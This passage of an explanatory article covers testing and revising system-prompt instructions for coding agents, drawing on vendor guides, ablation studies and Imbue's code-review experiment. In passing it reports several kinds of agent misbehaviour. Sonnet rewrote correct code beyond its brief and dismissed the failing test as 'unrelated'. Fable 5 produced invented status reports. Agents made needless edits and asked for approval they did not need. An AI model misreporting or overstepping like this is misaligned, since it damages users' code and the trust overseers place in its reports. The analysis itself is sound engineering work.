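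The result also depends on whether the developer deletes the line or replaces it with another. Deleting "try the simplest approach first" measures the effect of having the line at all. Replacing it with "choose the most thorough approach" measures the difference between two instructions, which could be much larger. *Agents that Matter* (2026) found a similar problem when assigning credit within teams of agents. In two setups, removing the coding agent lowered success by more than 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, but improving its prompt raised success by only 0.02 to 0.03.

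Small differences in wording can also change the results. Liu rewrote the component texts in three ways meant to be equivalent. Tool use alone beat all five components together every time, by 3%, 20% and 13%, but the ranking of the six combinations tested changed a lot. A developer who finds that one version of "keep it simple" does harm should test a few paraphrases before concluding that the idea itself is the problem.

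Deleting a line also moves everything after it. In a preliminary test, Liu put the same components in different orders, and for planning with tool use, the best order scored 62% higher than the worst. Xie and colleagues avoided changes in order by keeping their lines in a fixed sequence, but the lines' exact positions still shifted as others were added or removed.

Finally, deleting a line shortens the prompt, which could itself change behaviour. Replacing the line with neutral text of the same length controls for this. Liu tried meaningless padding and concluded that length didn't explain the interference, because agents with padding scored only 0.02 to 0.03, far below agents with real components. But agents without tool use scored about the same, so the padding had probably replaced the tool instructions too. A better test would keep the tool instructions and pad only the rest.

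### Asking the model which line mattered

Asking the model why it acted as it did is no substitute for these tests. One user of roman01la's patch did something similar when they asked Claude to search its own system prompt for "anything that would nerf you" and rewrite it. The user was happy with the result, but Claude had chosen the lines by reading them, without testing their effects.

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) measured how well models answer such questions. In one test, they divided a prompt into three parts, removed each in turn, and recorded how often the model's answer changed. They then asked the model which removal would change its answer most.

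Claude Opus 4.7 misidentified which part of a simple prompt most influenced its answer. The prompt asked how many hours two people would need to finish a jigsaw puzzle, then told the model to give a smaller number than the correct one. Opus ignored that last instruction and gave the correct answer, one hour, all five times. Removing the instruction changed nothing, while removing the request for an answer in hours changed every answer, usually to 60. Yet Opus named the instruction to give a smaller number as the most influential part. It had picked the most conspicuous line, as a person reading the prompt might.

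Six leading models averaged 0.81 out of 1 on this kind of question, but Zeng and colleagues warn that a simple guessing rule can also produce high raw scores. They compared 18 models with such rules across nine kinds of question about the models' own behaviour. On a scale where 0 means no better than the rule and 1 is the maximum, the best model averaged 0.147.

Models also showed no consistent advantage in explaining themselves. After training on one of these tasks, a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model could predict its own. An agent's explanation of its own mistake may therefore be no better than another model's guess from the same prompt. Zeng and colleagues suggest using such explanations as hypotheses, which a developer can check by changing the prompt and rerunning the tasks.

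## Whether to rewrite, limit or delete general instructions

A developer who finds that a general instruction does harm can rewrite it instead of deleting it. Somebody usually added the instruction to fix a problem, and the problem may return without it. The developer can specify what the instruction covers or when it applies, or point the model to a standard in the project it's working on.

| Remedy | Original line | Revised line |
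|---|---|---|
| Say what the line covers | Be extra concise. | Keep messages to the user short. Read, test and think as much as the task needs. |
| Say when it applies | Always verify front-end changes. | When a change affects how a page works, run the app and check it. |
| Point to a standard in the surroundings | Write no comments by default. | Comment about as much as the surrounding code does. |
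| Delete it | Double-check your answer. | (nothing) |

Anthropic has used or recommended versions of all four remedies. A developer can also keep a line but send it only to the model that needed it. Test results support some of these remedies, but much of the published guidance is only advice.

### Saying what a line covers

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to one of the company's 2026 models, has a more precise exemption than the one in Claude Code's old "Output efficiency" passage. It suggests telling the model not to describe options it won't pursue, then adds "This does not apply to thinking blocks." The model can still compare several fixes in its reasoning, as long as it doesn't list them all for the user.

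OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends naming what a short answer must keep, such as the supporting evidence, any important caveat and the next step. It also suggests checking whether "Be concise" is still useful, because GPT-5.6 already writes less than GPT-5.5 and the instruction can make its replies too brief.

These are suggestions without published results. The closest thing to a test is in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*. When asked for an open-ended feature, Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes fixes nearby code or adds more test files than the change needs. Anthropic wrote a paragraph telling the model to report such extras instead of building them. It ends with "This is about extras only" and an instruction to implement everything the task asks for. With this paragraph added, unrequested additions and permanent test code fell substantially "with no measurable change in task success".

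Anthropic gives no figures and reports a result only for the whole paragraph, so it is unclear whether the last sentence protected the requested features or Fable 5.1 would have built them all anyway.

### Saying when it applies

Cat Wu of the Claude Code team described this remedy to Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. The team reviewed the system prompt and found instructions that were "90% true". One was to always verify front-end changes (changes to what users see), which is wasteful if the user only wants a few words on a page replaced. In the new wording, the team explains why checking the server's responses usually isn't enough and asks Claude to run the app after larger changes. Wu wasn't fully satisfied with that either, because it's unclear what counts as large and a small change may need a test too.

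*What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) shows a similar change in Claude's chat prompt between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The old prompt banned bullet points from reports and explanations unless the person asked for a list. The new one allows them when the content is complicated enough that they help. Anthropic explains that earlier models used too many bullets, while Fable 5.1 tends to use too little formatting. Keeping the old rule would probably have made that problem worse.

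The best evidence for stating a condition in an instruction comes from the study of already-fixed bugs. Telling agents to change nothing if the bug was gone greatly reduced needless edits, but it also made them leave more partly fixed bugs alone.

When an instruction includes a condition, the model has to decide whether the condition applies, and the developer may never see that decision. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that a code reviewer told to "only report high-severity issues" may follow this literally and report less. If the model wrongly rates a serious bug as minor, the bug won't appear in the review. Anthropic advises asking for every issue and filtering the list in a separate step.

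### Pointing to a standard in the surroundings

Anthropic kept Claude Code's rule against comments for a long time because older models often wrote incorrect comments without it. For its newer models, Anthropic replaced the rule with an instruction to match the "comment density, naming, and idiom" of the surrounding code.

Under the new line, Claude should write many comments in a heavily commented project and few in a sparsely commented one. The line gives less guidance in an empty project, and in a badly documented one, following it means continuing the poor documentation. Anthropic hasn't published a separate test of the line.

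This remedy would be harder to apply to "try the simplest approach first". Existing code can show how many helper functions a project's developers like to have, but not how long they spent looking for the cause of a bug.

### Deleting a line, or limiting it to one model

Anthropic recommends deleting lines that tell Opus 5 to verify its work. Opus 5 does this without being told, so the lines make it check too much. Anthropic says removing them saves tokens "with no loss in quality", but again gives no figures.

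The same line can still be useful on another model. For every current model except Opus 5, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends asking Claude to check its answer before finishing. For Fable 5, Anthropic recommends explicit checks at regular intervals during long tasks. A developer who deleted every verification line after switching to Opus 5 might want some of them back for Fable 5.

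Limiting an instruction to one model keeps it from affecting models it wasn't written for. Anthropic promised to do this in April, after its word limits had reached other models, and by July Claude Code had a different system prompt for each model. However, each prompt needs its own tests. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of separate prompts with a shared one, but separate prompts make sense if models differ as much as these guides suggest.

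### The 80% cut to Claude Code's prompt

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". It concluded that it had been constraining Claude too much. When instructions conflicted, Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but this required more reasoning.

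Prompts captured by an outside source show a cut of roughly the same size. The Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* found that the prompt for Opus had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830 (a 69% cut), or to 514 (an 81% cut) with Claude's memory feature turned off. Two smaller models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, still received 2,094 words, including the rules against abstractions, error handling and comments.

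Anthropic moved some of the missing text instead of deleting it. Guidance on verification and code review went into skills, which Claude loads when it needs them, and advice about tools went into the tools' own descriptions. Anthropic also removed worked examples, because newer models came up with better ideas without them. The result therefore concerns a prompt that was both shortened and reorganised. It can't show that any particular line was useless, because the gain from removing a harmful line could have hidden the loss from removing a good one. The "simplest approach" line had apparently gone by 10 April, so the July result probably isn't evidence about it.

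OpenAI reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut tokens by 41–66% in a sample of its internal coding-agent runs. It calls these ranges "directional" and expects results to vary. It mainly advises removing repeated instructions, examples and long tool descriptions, so the gain may have little to do with general instructions. It recommends removing one group at a time and rerunning the same evaluations.

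### The argument for deletion

The argument for deleting general instructions, instead of rewriting them, has three premises:

1. A general rule is wrong for some tasks.
2. Newer models follow rules closely, including when the rule is wrong.
3. Newer models judge well without the rule.

If all three are true, deletion should improve results on the exceptions and cost little on everything else.

Few people would dispute that general rules are sometimes wrong, and the comment rule is a clear example. But being wrong sometimes isn't enough to justify deletion. Suppose a rule gives the right decision on a share r of tasks. The model follows it on a share f of tasks and otherwise uses its own judgement, which is right on a share j. If these are independent, deleting the rule changes the share of right decisions by

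$$j - \bigl[f r + (1-f)\,j\bigr] = f\,(j-r).$$

Deleting a rule helps only if the model's own judgement is right more often than the rule. How closely the model follows rules affects the size of the change in accuracy but not its direction. For example, if a rule is right 90% of the time and the model follows it 95% of the time, deleting it gains 6.7 percentage points when the model's own judgement is right 97% of the time. Deletion loses 9.5 points if that judgement is right only 80% of the time, as an older model's might be.

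The formula slightly overstates the case for deletion, because a good model will ignore a rule mostly when the rule is wrong. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a rule that stops a model from deleting one database may justify a lot of unnecessary caution. A developer can also raise r by rewriting the rule, which is what Wu means by softening an instruction until it is "100% accurate". Deletion therefore has to work better than the best version of the rule, not just the original.

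The evidence that newer models follow rules closely is mixed. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 reads prompts in a "literal and thorough manner". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in skills and AGENTS.md files, and that conflicting guidance may make it stop work early. Repeating "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval unnecessarily. Anthropic advises replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when" with "Use this tool when" for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which may otherwise use the tool too often.

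These warnings come from companies that can observe a great deal of model use, but they aren't measurements. In Huang and colleagues' tests, even the most compliant model broke more than a fifth of the rules that went against its defaults. Anthropic also found that, at medium effort or above, telling Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking. Newer models may follow some kinds of instruction very closely and others hardly at all.

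Whether newer models judge well without a rule depends on the behaviour. Anthropic trusts its newer models to decide how much to comment, and Opus 5 to check its own work. But Fable 5.1 doesn't judge the scope of a task well on its own, since a paragraph about scope greatly reduced its unrequested additions. In Anthropic's tests, instructing Fable 5 to check every progress claim against a tool result nearly eliminated invented status reports.

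Practitioners have also reached both conclusions, and sometimes the same practitioner has reached both. The Product Compass deleted old guardrails from the files its agents use and found that Fable 5's output improved. Later, it wrote that Opus 5 "needs more instructions, not fewer", and kept eight blocks of rules after two weeks of use. Neither was a controlled test, but it's plausible that each conclusion was right for its model.

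### Losses that coding scores can miss

"No measurable loss" doesn't mean no loss. Suppose Anthropic ran 500 tasks once with each prompt, the outcomes differed on 10% of them, and the two scores came out equal. The 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{500}} \approx 2.8 \text{ points},$$

so the shorter prompt could still be nearly three points worse. Anthropic hasn't published the number of tasks, and it may have used many more. But the word limits had also passed weeks of testing before Anthropic found that they did harm.

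Coding scores also leave out much of how an agent behaves. Wu told Willison that the team doesn't have "complete confidence" in its prompt changes. The team optimises mainly for whether Claude solves a fully described task and passes the tests, but users also dislike it when Claude finishes two parts out of five and asks whether to continue, or suggests that it's time to sleep. The team was building evaluations for such habits but hadn't covered them all.

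The Product Compass made this kind of complaint about Opus 5. Five times in one session, the model finished the main work and then asked whether to update the documentation as well. There's no evidence that the shorter prompt caused this, but a coding benchmark would be unlikely to detect such an effect.

Smaller and older models may still need the full instructions, an objection Anthropic accepts. Willison pointed out that an instruction relying on a model's judgement may fail on a cheaper model, and Wu replied that this was why older models still had the full prompt. If a product sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one, a cut tested only on the large model may not be safe for the small one.

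A replacement instruction needs to be checked for side effects as carefully as a deletion. To stop Fable 5.1 from ending its turn early, Anthropic suggests telling it that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions, but warns that this can also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

### The case for keeping simplicity instructions

Language models still do more coding work than users ask for. Anthropic describes Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as creating extra files, unnecessary abstractions and flexibility nobody requested. Singh and Okcular (2025) warn in *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 may write more code than a simple design needs. Fable 5 can tidy or restructure code without being asked when it runs at high effort. The problem has lasted through several generations of models from two companies, so developers can't count on the next model to solve it.

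Extra code costs money even when it works, because somebody has to review and maintain it. The study of already-fixed bugs found that agents often edit code that is already correct, and every unnecessary edit could add a bug. Extra checking costs money too. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra may run broader tests than a small change requires, and suggests telling it to repeat tests only for a good reason.

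Anthropic still recommends something close to the old Claude Code line, "try the simplest approach first". To prevent unrequested refactoring by Fable 5, it suggests "do the simplest thing that works well", which has the advantage of requiring the solution to work well. The surrounding lines are about features and abstractions, not the length of messages, and they also warn against "half-finished implementations". Together with the successful test of the scope paragraph on Fable 5.1, this is a good reason to keep some instruction about simplicity, even on a strong model.

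The AI company Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (April 2026) shows that more thoroughness can harm correct code. In its experiment, one agent wrote a fix for a task from SWE-bench Pro, a second reviewed it and a third acted on the review. The extra steps didn't significantly change the average score across all tasks, but they sometimes helped. In one case, the review found real problems in an almost correct solution, and all four versions of the fixing agent then passed the remaining test.

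Imbue also ran the review on 15 solutions that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues with eight of them, requesting more tests in six cases and pointing out possible errors in two. After the fixing agent acted on the reviews, one solution no longer passed. Since the solutions started with perfect scores, this part of the experiment could only reveal harm. One failure among eight is too few to estimate the failure rate, which could be anywhere from under 1% to over 50%.

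One example shows how the damage happened, which is more informative than the rate. Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a web browser reads colours, and the reviewer asked only for more tests. Claude Sonnet added them but also rewrote the rounding. An existing test then failed because of that edit, but Sonnet dismissed the failure as "unrelated to our changes".

Longer reviews led Sonnet to make larger changes. It changed an average of 46 lines after receiving the full review and 19 after receiving a summary, compared with 11 and 9 for Opus. On one task, Sonnet changed four lines after reading the summary and passed 16 of 17 tests. After reading the full review, it changed 113 lines across eight files and passed only eight tests.

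Imbue originally told the fixing agent to fix the issues identified. It then tried softer instructions, such as fixing an issue only when confident, and found that they all reduced Sonnet's excess changes and removed its worst failures, but largely didn't affect Opus. This is direct evidence for stating when an instruction applies and for testing each model separately. An agent allowed to skip issues will presumably skip some real ones, so Imbue suggests that people review the issues it leaves unfixed.

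Imbue's result supports limiting what an agent changes more than limiting what it investigates. Sonnet did harm by rewriting code that nobody had complained about, while running the tests revealed the mistake. The scope paragraph for Fable 5.1 similarly restricts extra features and permanent test files but includes the instruction "Verify your work however you like".

Simplicity instructions are riskier when they affect how an agent understands the task. Singh and Okcular suggest the instruction "If any instruction is ambiguous, choose the simplest valid interpretation." This is sensible if the agent has first looked for the missing details. In Weinberger and Hozez's ambiguous task, agents with an efficiency instruction failed to do that.

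A developer who wants to keep the purpose of "try the simplest approach first" could write "Investigate as much as you need, then make the smallest change that fully solves the problem." Nobody has tested this wording, and it may not suit every model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says developers may see a coding agent repeat existing code instead of merging it. Asking that model for the smallest change could encourage more of this repetition.
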